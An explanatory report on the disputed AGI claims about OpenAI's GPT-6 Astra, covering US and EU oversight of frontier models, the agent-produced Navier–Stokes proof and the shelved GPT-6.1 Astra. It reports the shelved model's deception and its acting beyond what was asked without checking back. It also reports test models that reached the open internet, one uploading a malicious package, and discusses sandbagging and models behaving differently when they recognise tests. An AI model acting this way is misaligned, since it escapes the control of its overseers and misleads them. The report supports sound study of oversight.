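In October, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind still put AGI two to three years away. Google competes with OpenAI for customers and researchers, so he had a reason not to credit OpenAI with reaching it first. But he had already said in January, before Brockman's claim, that AI systems were nowhere near human-level AGI. His view is not a company position, since Blaise Agüera y Arcas, also at Google, dates AGI to the first large language models, several years earlier than Brockman does.

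Axios noted that Anthropic, Meta and Google all announced updates to their leading models in the same week as the Astra launch. In OpenAI's own table, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 led on the combined index. Like OpenAI, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so the two companies had opposite financial interests in whether investors saw Astra as the first AGI.

Elon Musk, whose company xAI also competes with OpenAI, told a court in 2024 that GPT-4, a much weaker model than Astra, was AGI. He would therefore find it hard to hold Astra to a higher standard. Yann LeCun says that even people lack general intelligence, so his objection does not depend on Astra.

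### Share prices and interest rates

American markets were closed for Labor Day on the Monday after Huang's post. According to Roytburg, on Tuesday 8 September shares in CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, rose 15%, and shares in SoftBank, a major investor in OpenAI, rose 2%. Nvidia's shares fell 2%. They had also fallen after Huang's announcement in March, by 0.3%.

Luria, the D.A. Davidson analyst, thought the market had responded in the shares of the companies that depend most on OpenAI. Nvidia might also have been expected to rise if traders believed that AGI had arrived and would need its chips, but Luria considered it "too big to grow". It had just reported quarterly revenue of $96 billion, more than double the figure a year earlier. In his view, traders sell Nvidia to buy shares in companies like CoreWeave.

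His explanation fits the prices, but it concerns OpenAI's competitive position. Investors had been worried about CoreWeave's debt, and a strong new model makes OpenAI more likely to be able to pay its suppliers, whether or not the model is AGI. The timing also makes the price changes hard to interpret, because OpenAI had released Astra the Thursday before, and traders on Tuesday were reacting to several days of news at once. A small fall in Nvidia's price could equally mean that investors rejected Huang's claim or that they had expected something like Astra for months.

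Halperin, the Virginia economist, told Roytburg that stocks "are a giant pain in the butt because they reflect many different things". OpenAI and Anthropic had no public share price. Competition between them might keep profits low, as it has for Uber and Lyft, and fear of what AI could do might push shares down. Real AGI could also, in theory, lower Nvidia's share price by raising interest rates, which would reduce the present value of future profits.

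Halperin would look instead at real interest rates, which are rates after inflation. Investors can read them from the yields on inflation-protected US government bonds. The reasoning is that people who expect to be much richer have less reason to save and more reason to borrow now, so lenders can charge more. As a rule of thumb, each extra percentage point of economic growth should add about one point to real rates. If AI were about to bring growth of 10% a year, as some developers suggest, real rates should be near 10%. They are far lower, although Roytburg reports that they have risen three to four points since 2021.

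Halperin has a stake in this indicator because he co-wrote a widely read 2023 analysis that used market prices to argue that investors did not expect transformative AI for decades. Its great advantage over share prices is that it does not depend on which company wins. But central banks and government borrowing also move real rates, so even a large rise would be hard to attribute to AI. A frightening new model could instead lower real rates, if investors bought government bonds for safety and drove down yields.

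Real rates also reflect investors' expectations about growth, which can be wrong. And growth is a poor measure of generality, for much the same reasons as profit is. A narrow system that did a few important jobs very cheaply could add more to growth than a general one that was expensive to run.

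## GPT-6 Astra: how governments responded

There is no sign that any government acted on GPT-6 Astra because Greg Brockman or Jensen Huang said that AGI had arrived. American officials had reviewed the model before either man made his claim. The European Union's cybersecurity agency got access within about a week of the release, but it deals with hacking threats, not general intelligence. The rules that apply to Astra depend on factors such as hacking ability, computing power and whether the model is on sale.

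### The American review before launch

OpenAI itself warned on 7 August, almost a month before the launch, that it could not rule out that Astra had "critical" hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's policy requires stronger safeguards at that level, during development as well as before release. The company expanded its tests and paused internal work that did not meet the stricter security requirements. Astra became the first model to receive the "critical" rating.

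The government's review followed an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order sets out a voluntary process:

1. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, using a classified benchmark of hacking ability, whether a model is a "covered frontier model".
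2. The developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
3. The developer and the government can choose those early partners together.

The 30 days therefore come before the limited preview, not just the public launch. Under the order, this process also cannot be read as authorizing a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit.

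In July, the law firm HSF Kramer (2026) noted that the administration had not published the framework's procedures, standards or definitions. The White House reportedly finished the framework in August without releasing it. In October, Conner (2026) still asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing them with foreign governments.

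Sam Altman confirmed just before the launch that the administration had reviewed Astra. He said the process was voluntary and added, "But we of course did it" (Axios, *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*, 2026). Greg Brockman told reporters that the government had asked for no changes (Constantin, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, 2026).

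Brockman's remark appears to be the only public account of the outcome, and it comes from the company under review. Even if complete, it does not support his claim about AGI. The order's benchmark measures hacking, so officials could have been satisfied with OpenAI's safeguards without judging whether Astra was generally intelligent.

### How voluntary the system is

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department showed what could happen to a developer that disagreed with the government. On 12 June it ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone within hours. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. Insurance Journal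 (2026) called the Commerce Department's order the most significant government incursion ever into an AI company's operations.

Accounts of what led to the order differ. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said a trusted partner had got past Fable's safeguards in a way that could make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the tester had found only a few minor software vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find. The Council on Foreign Relations mentions two other theories: that Anthropic had shared a powerful version with a South Korean telecommunications company without permission, and that the order was a continuation of Anthropic's feud with the Pentagon. None of these accounts mentions AGI.

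The legal basis is also uncertain, because the government did not publish it. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thinks the department probably used export rules that treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export. Those rules apply most clearly to a model's weights, but users of a hosted model never receive them, and export controls have not traditionally covered using software remotely. The government could argue that some answers, such as instructions for an attack, are themselves controlled technology. Rozenshtein finds this legal authority plausible, while an essay for the Harvard Law Review blog calls the rules a strained fit.

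Two weeks later the administration asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI agreed, replacing its planned general launch with a limited preview on 26 June. Altman announced the change as "bad news". Until the government approved a broad launch on about 8 July, it helped decide which outsiders could test OpenAI's claims about the model.

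Adam Conner, who also wrote the Lawfare article on the framework's open questions, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) that these steps add up to a licensing system in practice. In his view, no single step creates a licence, but a government request is hard to refuse after a competitor has lost two products for refusing one. He also worries that a secret process lets a president favour friendly companies or demand changes to models' outputs. He wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions, with public disclosure and court review.

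Conner works for a liberal think tank, but *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, also describes an involuntary preapproval system. A White House official denied this to CNBC in July, saying that the government does not approve private companies' releases, according to ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). Just Security points out that a formal permit system would need a statutory basis, which the order does not claim to have, and expects courts would quickly block such a system.

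Conner's description fits the summer's events better than the official's. A developer that expects punishment for refusing has little choice, whatever the order's wording. But the evidence for that expectation is one disputed case, and the government reportedly had no plans to use export controls on other models with similar hacking skills. Astra's release adds little evidence, because OpenAI took part and, by Brockman's account, the government asked for nothing. It did not show what would have happened if OpenAI had refused a request for a delay. Astra went first to business users in OpenAI's Daybreak programme, and it is unclear whether officials had any say in choosing them.

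### What the EU can demand under Article 92

The European Commission gained its powers over general-purpose models a month before Astra's release. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Office has been able to investigate the models' developers and fine them up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

Article 92 of the AI Act allows the office to evaluate a model itself. The official text, in the European Commission's *Article 92*, gives two grounds for doing so:

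- **Compliance:** the office wants to know whether the developer is meeting its obligations, and the documents it has requested are not enough to tell.
- **Systemic risk:** the office is investigating a risk at EU level from one of the most powerful models, in particular after an alert from its panel of independent scientists.

The office consults a board of member states before an evaluation. It may then hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about internal tests and safeguards. If it demands access, it must give its reasons, set a deadline, and state the fines for refusing.

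*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) came into force on 10 August. It lets the European Commission ask for access to a model's weights, its source code and the servers that host it. The Commission can demand every level of access that the developer's own employees have. It can also require the developer to switch off any logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing, which makes it harder for the developer to recognise the test and behave differently.

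This is far more access than customers get to a hosted model such as Astra. The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) illustrates the limits of ordinary access with a test of OpenAI's o3 by METR, an independent evaluator. METR warned that its setup was not robust to "sandbagging", so the model could have done badly on purpose without METR noticing. The institute, which campaigns for stricter AI safety rules, also complained that the draft did not require the Commission to publish even a summary of its findings. Officials could therefore learn a great deal about a disputed model that the public might never see.

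The Commission has to wait for a model's release before evaluating it under Article 92, which covers only general-purpose models. The Act's definition of "general-purpose AI model" excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, according to the wording reproduced by Springlex. A developer can therefore keep a powerful system internal without exposing it to an evaluation.

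In urgent cases, however, the July rules let the Commission order interim measures, including "preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market". To stop a launch this way, the Commission would first need preliminary evidence that the developer had broken the Act, which would be hard to gather without access to the model. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said in the week of Astra's release that the EU was working on a blueprint for testing models before deployment, according to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026). That work suggests the Commission's existing powers are not enough.

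CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the AI Office has also relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and expects to use its formal powers when those fall short. Its enforcement team started with only 36 people, so it probably could not evaluate every major model.

### What officials said about Astra

A European Commission spokesperson confirmed in September that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was testing Astra and Anthropic's Mythos 5. ENISA had waited five months for Mythos, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). In May, 30 members of the European Parliament had called for the agency to get access because they feared a new generation of AI hacking tools.

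The Commission has not said that it used its power under the AI Act to examine models, although The Next Web presents the tests as an application of the Act. That power is in Article 92, not Article 55 as The Next Web reports. OpenAI may have given the Commission access voluntarily, as it had with an earlier model. The spokesperson's confirmation concerned access for a cybersecurity agency, not Brockman's claim. The AI Office does not appear to have commented on whether Astra is AGI.

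The coverage of the launch also doesn't quote a statement on Astra from Britain's AI Security Institute. The institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 earlier in the year and found that it passed 71.4% of a set of expert-level hacking tasks, according to Raconteur. Altman said it was important to work closely with safety institutes in the US and Britain. He did not say that the British institute had tested Astra, though it could have done so without publishing anything.

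The same coverage quotes no Chinese official on Astra. This is weak evidence that the Chinese government had nothing to say, because the reporters were writing for American and European readers and may not have asked for comment.

On 14 September, President Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. That remark was about extinction, not whether a current model is AGI. On 4 October, he announced a task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, the Washington Examiner reported. There is no evidence that Brockman's claim prompted either the remark or the task force.

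The same is true of the talks between the United States and China. After a summit in September, the US announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for dealing with AI incidents. In November Trump said he and President Xi Jinping had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Both governments had many other reasons to talk. In September, for instance, Anthropic revealed that four of its models had reached the open internet during badly configured tests, and that one had uploaded a malicious package to a public software library.

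### What triggers a duty

Several different events can bring a model under a rule, and Astra met at least some of the conditions.

| Trigger | Source of the rule | Consequence | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| High score on a classified hacking benchmark | US executive order | Developer can offer the government early access | Reviewed, but its classification is not public |
| "Critical" hacking rating | OpenAI's own policy | Stronger safeguards during development and before release | Yes |
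| Letter imposing export controls | US Commerce Department | Developer needs a licence to give foreigners access | No letter reported |
| Placing a general-purpose model on the market | EU AI Act | Documentation and copyright duties, possible evaluation | Yes, once on sale in the EU |
| More than 10²⁵ computing operations in training | EU AI Act | Presumption of systemic risk, with duties to test and report incidents | Almost certainly |

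OpenAI has not published how much computing power it used, but the last entry is a safe guess. If each of the 100,000 chips Huang mentioned performed 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, a reasonable assumption for a current flagship chip, together they would pass the threshold in about 28 hours.

Neither the executive order nor the AI Act uses AGI as a trigger, and no law in force anywhere appears to. The AI Act comes closest with its definition of a general-purpose model, which must display "significant generality" and perform a wide range of tasks competently. "Significant generality" is as vague as most definitions of AGI, but it causes less trouble because the threshold is low and nobody would seriously argue that Astra falls short of it.

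A proposed American law, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, goes further. It would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause the development of advanced AI until a federal regulator had set safety rules. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced it on 3 September, the day OpenAI released Astra, so they must have prepared it before Brockman's briefing. Their summary defines superintelligence as a system that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks, or that somebody could easily modify to do so.

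Despite the bill's title, its definition is closer to one of AGI. Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind reserve "superintelligence" for a system that outperforms everybody, but the ban could cover one that only matched people. Chen and colleagues, who argued in *Nature* that current models already have general intelligence, might conclude that the ban covered products already on sale. The wording on easy modification would cause further disputes, because a court might well apply it to a change of memory software like the one that raised Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score.

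### Should AGI be a legal trigger?

The existing triggers can miss the dangers that come from a model's breadth of ability. A model that could do most office work unsupervised but was mediocre at hacking might never count as a "covered frontier model" under the American order. It could still put many people out of work or act in ways its developer could not control. A law based on general ability would apply to such a model even if it was not exceptional at any one dangerous task.

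An AGI trigger would also give companies a reason to use the term carefully. Brockman could announce an "AGI era" without defining AGI because the announcement had no consequences. If such a claim led to inspections, OpenAI would have to decide what it meant by AGI and whether it could prove the claim.

But a legal duty needs a condition that a regulator can check and a court can enforce. Even OpenAI's definition of AGI is unsettled. On launch day, Franzen and Constantin reported two different versions of it. A regulator could write its own definition but would still need an accepted test for AGI, and none exists.

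If a company's own declaration triggered the duty, the company could avoid it by keeping quiet. OpenAI and Microsoft struggled with similar incentives in their contract and eventually dropped AGI from it. Brockman's claim would not have triggered such a law anyway, because he called it a personal opinion.

A law that applied only once AGI arrived could also come too late. Governments became alarmed about Mythos's hacking skills in the spring, months before Brockman's claim about Astra, and such a law would not have covered Mythos. A narrow system that designed dangerous viruses might never qualify as AGI, however much harm it could do.

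The existing triggers are flawed because outsiders cannot check a classified benchmark, OpenAI rates its own models, and computing power is only a rough guide to what a model can do. These are good reasons to improve the triggers, but using AGI as the trigger instead would not solve the problem of measurement. A better approach is to regulate the abilities that make AGI worrying. The European Commission already says that a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive in whether it classes the model as a systemic risk. Regulators can test both without agreeing on a definition of general intelligence.

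The concept of AGI may still be useful for planning. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) calls for a European preparedness plan. A government can prepare for widespread job losses or a sudden shift in military power without deciding which model will count as the first AGI, much as it can prepare for a recession without knowing when it will begin.

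## OpenAI's unreleased models of autumn 2026

Five days after releasing Astra, OpenAI announced that a stronger model, which nobody outside the company could use, had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics. On 28 September it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, because the model had not met the company's safety standards. Outsiders could check the first model's proof without using the model, but they had little more than a company statement to go on for GPT-6.1 Astra.

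### What the internal model proved

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and engineers use them in aircraft design and weather forecasting. For a fluid that cannot be compressed, they are:

∂*u*/∂*t* + (*u* · ∇)*u* + ∇*p* = Δ*u* + *f*,  ∇ · *u* = 0

Here *u* is the fluid's velocity, *p* is its pressure and *f* is any outside force, such as the push of a propeller. The term Δ*u* represents viscosity, the internal friction that tends to smooth out motion. The second equation rules out compression.

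For about 90 years, mathematicians did not know whether a smooth three-dimensional fluid flow could break down, with its speed growing without limit in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. Its official description lists four statements, and a proof of any one settles the question. Statements A and B are that without an outside force the flow always stays smooth, in unbounded space (A) or in space that repeats periodically (B). Statements C and D are that in the same two settings, some smooth starting flow and smooth force lead to a breakdown. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the model proved C and D.

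In the model's example, the fluid starts at rest and a smooth force sets it moving, so the proof doesn't settle whether a fluid with no force on it could also break down. Lei and Ren (2026), in *A Simplified Proof of Finite-time Blowup of Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing*, mention that the mathematicians Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster have announced that a fluid can break down without any force.

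The fluid forms a vortex that spirals inward and stretches. In Lei and Ren's version, the width of its core shrinks roughly as the square root of the time left before the breakdown. When the time left falls by a factor of 100, the core is about a tenth as wide and a tenth as long, so it has about a thousandth of the volume, and the fluid in it moves about ten times as fast. Kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, so the core has about a tenth of its earlier energy. The speed can therefore grow without limit while the total energy stays finite.

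The hard part was keeping the force smooth, because a vortex like this would normally need an infinite force near the end. The model added rapid oscillations to the flow, and their average effect cancels the part of the vortex's motion that would have needed the infinite force.

### How Astra checked the proof

OpenAI gave the finished argument to GPT-6 Astra, which spent 17 hours translating it into Lean and checking it. Lean is a programming language for mathematics that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and from results already proved. OpenAI published the files, so anyone can rerun the check and, as The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* pointed out, readers do not have to take the company's word for the mathematics. People still have to confirm that the statement in Lean is the one mathematicians wanted to prove, according to Quanta Magazine's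 *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*.

The Lean proof differs slightly from the proof in the 166-page paper that OpenAI published with it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, compared some steps of the two. In one lemma, the paper controls a quantity using four extra derivatives of a function, whereas the Lean version needs five. For another estimate, the Lean version proves a different bound by a different argument. Bastounis and his colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct, and they do not claim that the paper is wrong, but they argue that the Lean check does not verify the paper's own reasoning.

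They also ran a simpler test, giving Astra a false argument for a true statement about the polynomial *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 and asking it to write that argument in Lean. Astra corrected the mistake and returned a valid proof. This behaviour is useful, but it makes the Lean file less informative about the internal model. If Astra also repaired gaps in the Navier–Stokes argument, which nobody has shown, part of the checked proof is Astra's work.

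Mathematicians had little doubt about the result but found the paper very hard to read. "The paper is not written for humans," Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026). He expected it to become useful after serious rewriting. Zhen Lei and Xiao Ren of Fudan University have since done much of that rewriting. They first explained the construction in *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I* (2026) and *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II* (2026). On 27 November they published their own simplified proof, which removes several stages of the original and replaces an infinite series of corrections to the vortex with a finite construction.

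OpenAI has said it does not intend to claim the prize. The Next Web found this suspicious, arguing that a company that had clearly solved the problem would claim the money. But nobody could claim it yet. The Clay Mathematics Institute considers a solution only after it has been published in a qualifying outlet, at least two years have passed, and mathematicians have generally accepted it. The million-dollar prize is also less than OpenAI spent finding the proof.

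### What a checked proof leaves unknown

Outsiders could verify this proof without access to the model because a proof's correctness doesn't depend on who wrote it. For the same reason, they cannot tell from the proof how much help the model had. Almost everything they know about that comes from OpenAI, which disclosed a good deal.

On 1 September, the company's staff set the model to work as a large number of agents, copies that could run code, read a stored version of the internet and message each other. They gave statements A and B to some groups of agents and C and D to others. They also set easier problems, including the same question for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. Nearly 100 agents solved the Euler problem for a fluid with no outside force in about 50 hours. The staff then decided that Navier–Stokes was the most promising prize problem, moved agents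 to it and gave them the Euler solution. They used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them to others. During the work, they switched to a version of the model that had received further training.

This was substantial guidance. OpenAI's description makes it sound like managing a research team, with the agents supplying the mathematics, but the announcement does not include the prompts. A prompt that named the right approach would help much more than one that said "try another approach". OpenAI offered to show the prompts to Alpöge and Buckmaster, who are well qualified to judge them but are also parties to a dispute over credit.

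That dispute began because Buckmaster, of New York University, and Alpöge, who works for Anthropic, had spent almost a year on related problems. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) recounts that they used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex. OpenAI says it started its work after hearing rumours that somebody had solved two of the prize problems. Buckmaster believes that the company knew more about the pair's approach than it admitted. In Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, Sébastien Bubeck, who was lead author on the "Sparks" paper and now works at OpenAI, denied that the company had used the pair's prompts or proofs to prompt its models. OpenAI says nobody looked up the pair's data, but it could not rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products had helped improve its models.

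OpenAI's training records could settle that last point, but the company has not published them. Even if OpenAI's account is accurate, the rumour was useful, because researchers who think a problem has just been solved know it is worth spending millions on. According to Quanta Magazine, both teams also relied heavily on methods that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed in Spain. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the prize problem, called them the heroes of the story.

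The proof is evidence about a large, expensive system of agents more than about one model, because a customer with a single copy of the model might get a much worse result. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents working at once and took about 88 hours from the launch of the first agents. The agents produced roughly 130 billion tokens, or about 13 million each, which is the length of about a hundred novels. Bubeck put the cost at several million dollars. NPR estimated $6 million to $10 million at the public price of OpenAI's best released model, and $15 million to $20 million for all the problems the agents attempted.

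Selection also matters in judging the result, because OpenAI set its agents on all six open Millennium problems and a few others. "We didn't expect it to solve any," said Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher quoted in The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026). One prize problem out of six is astonishing, but it is not a success rate, because the staff moved agents off the other five once Navier–Stokes looked promising. OpenAI did disclose the failures. If it had announced only the success, outsiders would not have known how many problems it had tried.

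This limits what the proof shows about AGI, though the proof is no less impressive as mathematics. OpenAI did not call the model AGI in its announcement. Mathematics is only one of the ten domains that Hendrycks and colleagues test, and GPT-5 had already scored full marks in it. OpenAI reported "unprecedented performance in our benchmarks" without giving scores. The model may be just as strong at law, office work or unfamiliar games, but outsiders would have to test it on those tasks to know.

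Some tests of AGI also depend on how much human help the system had. Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage's list includes scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, made with little or no human help. A mathematical proof is not eligible for a Nobel, but many people would put this one in the same class. However, they cannot check whether OpenAI's staff gave only "little" help.

### The Olympiad results of 2025

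OpenAI had faced similar questions in July 2025, over a much easier set of problems. On 19 July it announced that an experimental reasoning model had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The model scored 35 points out of 42, the minimum for a gold medal. OpenAI had recruited three former medallists to grade the answers. It published the proofs but said it would not release a model this good at mathematics for several months.

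Two days later Google DeepMind announced the same score for an advanced version of its Gemini model. The Olympiad's coordinators had graded its answers by the same criteria as the students'. Thang Luong, who led Google's effort, objected that OpenAI could not properly claim a medal without using the official marking guidelines, since losing a single point would have meant silver. Demis Hassabis added that Google had waited because the organisers wanted the students to have their celebration first. OpenAI replied that it had announced its result after the closing ceremony, as an organiser had asked.

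Official grading made Google's score more reliable, but Gregor Dolinar, the Olympiad's president, said the organisers could not verify how much computing power the companies had used or whether people had helped the models. The mathematician Terence Tao compared such conditions to changing the contest's rules for a human team. Students would do much better with several days per problem, or if a team submitted only its best attempt and withdrew quietly when it had no good one. Using Lean would not have met this objection either, because it can check a proof in place of the graders but can't show how the proof was produced.

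### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI confirmed only after a Wall Street Journal report that it had dropped GPT-6.1 Astra, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown what the company considered high levels of deception. It had also been willing to go beyond what people had asked without checking back for directions.

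The second fault is related to what would have made the model valuable. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, reports that people expected the model to improve on Astra particularly at handling tasks without human help. More autonomy would also bring a model closer to the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter. But a system that keeps working unsupervised and misreports what it has done is worse for most employers than one that stops to ask.

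Jain's statement lists the kinds of behaviour that worried OpenAI but does not include how often they occurred or how the model compared with Astra. The reports by Ray, Gangwar and Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, are all based on information from the company or newspaper accounts of its internal testing. No outside evaluator appears to have published results for the model. "High levels of deception" could therefore mean that the model lied in one test in ten or one in a thousand.

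It is also unclear whether OpenAI's staff kept using the model. Jain said the company wanted its models to be safe both during internal work and after release. That shows OpenAI was considering internal risks, but it could withhold a model from release without switching it off. OpenAI was more definite in an earlier case. Fortune (2026) reported that the company had deactivated another unreleased model, which it did not name, after a security incident in the summer.

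Most news coverage attributed the decision to caution, and Gangwar's headline presents the model's misbehaviour as fact. A more sceptical reading is that the story was good publicity, because it made OpenAI look responsible and its technology seem almost too powerful to sell. Critics said the same in 2019, when OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, for fear of misuse. OpenAI published it nine months later.

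OpenAI seems more likely to have acted out of caution than for publicity. It gave up a planned launch while competing with Anthropic and preparing to sell shares, and most companies would not choose to tell investors that their newest product was deceptive. It also commented only after a newspaper had the story. Still, a decision made for safety can also be good for a company's image. Judging how serious the problem was would require the test results.

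### What oversight reaches a model before release

Most rules for AI models apply when a company puts a model on the market. The American voluntary review takes place shortly before then, and the European Commission can evaluate models under Article 92 afterwards. A model that stays inside the company can fall outside both, so other arrangements matter more for such a model.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the clearest example of a law that covers internal use. Its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Such a company must:

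- publish a framework that explains, among other things, how it manages catastrophic risks from using its models internally
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of those risks, every three months or on another reasonable schedule
- report critical safety incidents within 15 days

The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, for example through weapons, cyberattacks or a model escaping its developer's control. Its definition of a critical incident includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's public statement gives too little detail to tell whether GPT-6.1 Astra's deception qualifies, and the law exempts companies' incident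 reports and risk summaries from public records requests.

SB 53 therefore gives officials information about unreleased models that the public does not get. Officials rely on the company for this information because the law does not require outside testing. The main checks on the company's honesty are a ban on false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, protection for employees who report dangers, and fines of up to $1 million per violation. A fine of that size would matter little to OpenAI, but a public finding that it had misled the state could do more damage.

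The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, is voluntary but helps companies show that they comply with the AI Act. For the most powerful models, it asks developers to assess risks throughout a model's life, including during development. They must also give the Commission's AI Office a detailed report by the time the model goes on sale, normally after independent outside evaluators have examined it. If a company cancels the release, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, that report never falls due. The preamble to the Act also suggests that its rules do not cover a model used only for internal processes, unless those processes are essential to a product or affect people's rights.

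Some companies publish risk reports that cover their internal models. These reports can disclose more than the law requires, but the company decides what to include. An invited assessor can check the company's account. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, the evaluator METR used internal data to estimate how quickly Anthropic's models were improving. It concluded that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR also found that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

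METR's work shows that an assessor who depends on an invitation can still publicly disagree with its host. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up, and a company that expects a bad result can invite nobody. An assessor with similar access to OpenAI's Navier–Stokes project could have read the prompts and counted the failed attempts, which outsiders can't do from the proof.

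### The proposals of late 2026

Several American proposals would replace the invitation with a right of access. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators who work inside the laboratories. Under his proposal, the government could block risky training, and a developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

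In December, the news site Transformer compared three bills in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, so SB 53 would remain in force. As of 4 December, none had become law, and the SAFE AI Act was still a discussion draft with one Republican backer.

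| Proposal | Distinctive feature | Effect on a model that stays internal |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's plan | Evaluators inside laboratories, and a wait before a much stronger model helps build its successor | Direct, because both apply before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | Direct |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Government approval before the release of an advanced model | The approval rule would not apply unless the company sought to release it |
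| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | A regulator, but no binding federal safety standards | Would depend on how the regulator used its powers |

The two OpenAI cases show most clearly how requiring official approval differs from having evaluators inside the company. Under an approval rule like the MONITOR Act's, OpenAI could have used its Navier–Stokes model internally without permission, and it would have abandoned GPT-6.1 Astra before officials had to make a decision. Evaluators inside the company could have examined both models during development.

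The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm third parties. Companies would then have a financial reason to control their models even if no evaluator was watching, and that reason would be just as strong for an internal model that caused damage outside the company. But most of the act's measures would take effect 18 months after passage, which would be mid-2028 even if Congress passed it in January 2027. By comparison, a model that OpenAI started training in late August 2026 had solved a Millennium problem by 5 September.

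### Secrecy, security and the advantage of large firms

Evaluators inside a company would learn a great deal, but they might not be able to tell anyone. Companies have a fair reason to protect training methods that rivals could copy, but outsiders cannot tell whether a redaction protects a method or hides an embarrassing result. A law could reduce this problem by requiring evaluators to publish their conclusions and say how much evidence the company had withheld, much as METR did. The public would still have to trust the evaluators, but would not have to rely on the company alone.

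Security is a stronger objection to some forms of access than to others. An unreleased model may have dangerous skills and few safeguards, and a thief who copied its weights could keep them indefinitely. Sending the weights to a government laboratory would create another place to steal them from. Having evaluators work on the company's own machines avoids that, although spies could still target each additional person with access. The evaluators may also grow too close to the staff they work beside. Regulators could rotate them between companies, but the evaluators would then know each company's systems less well.

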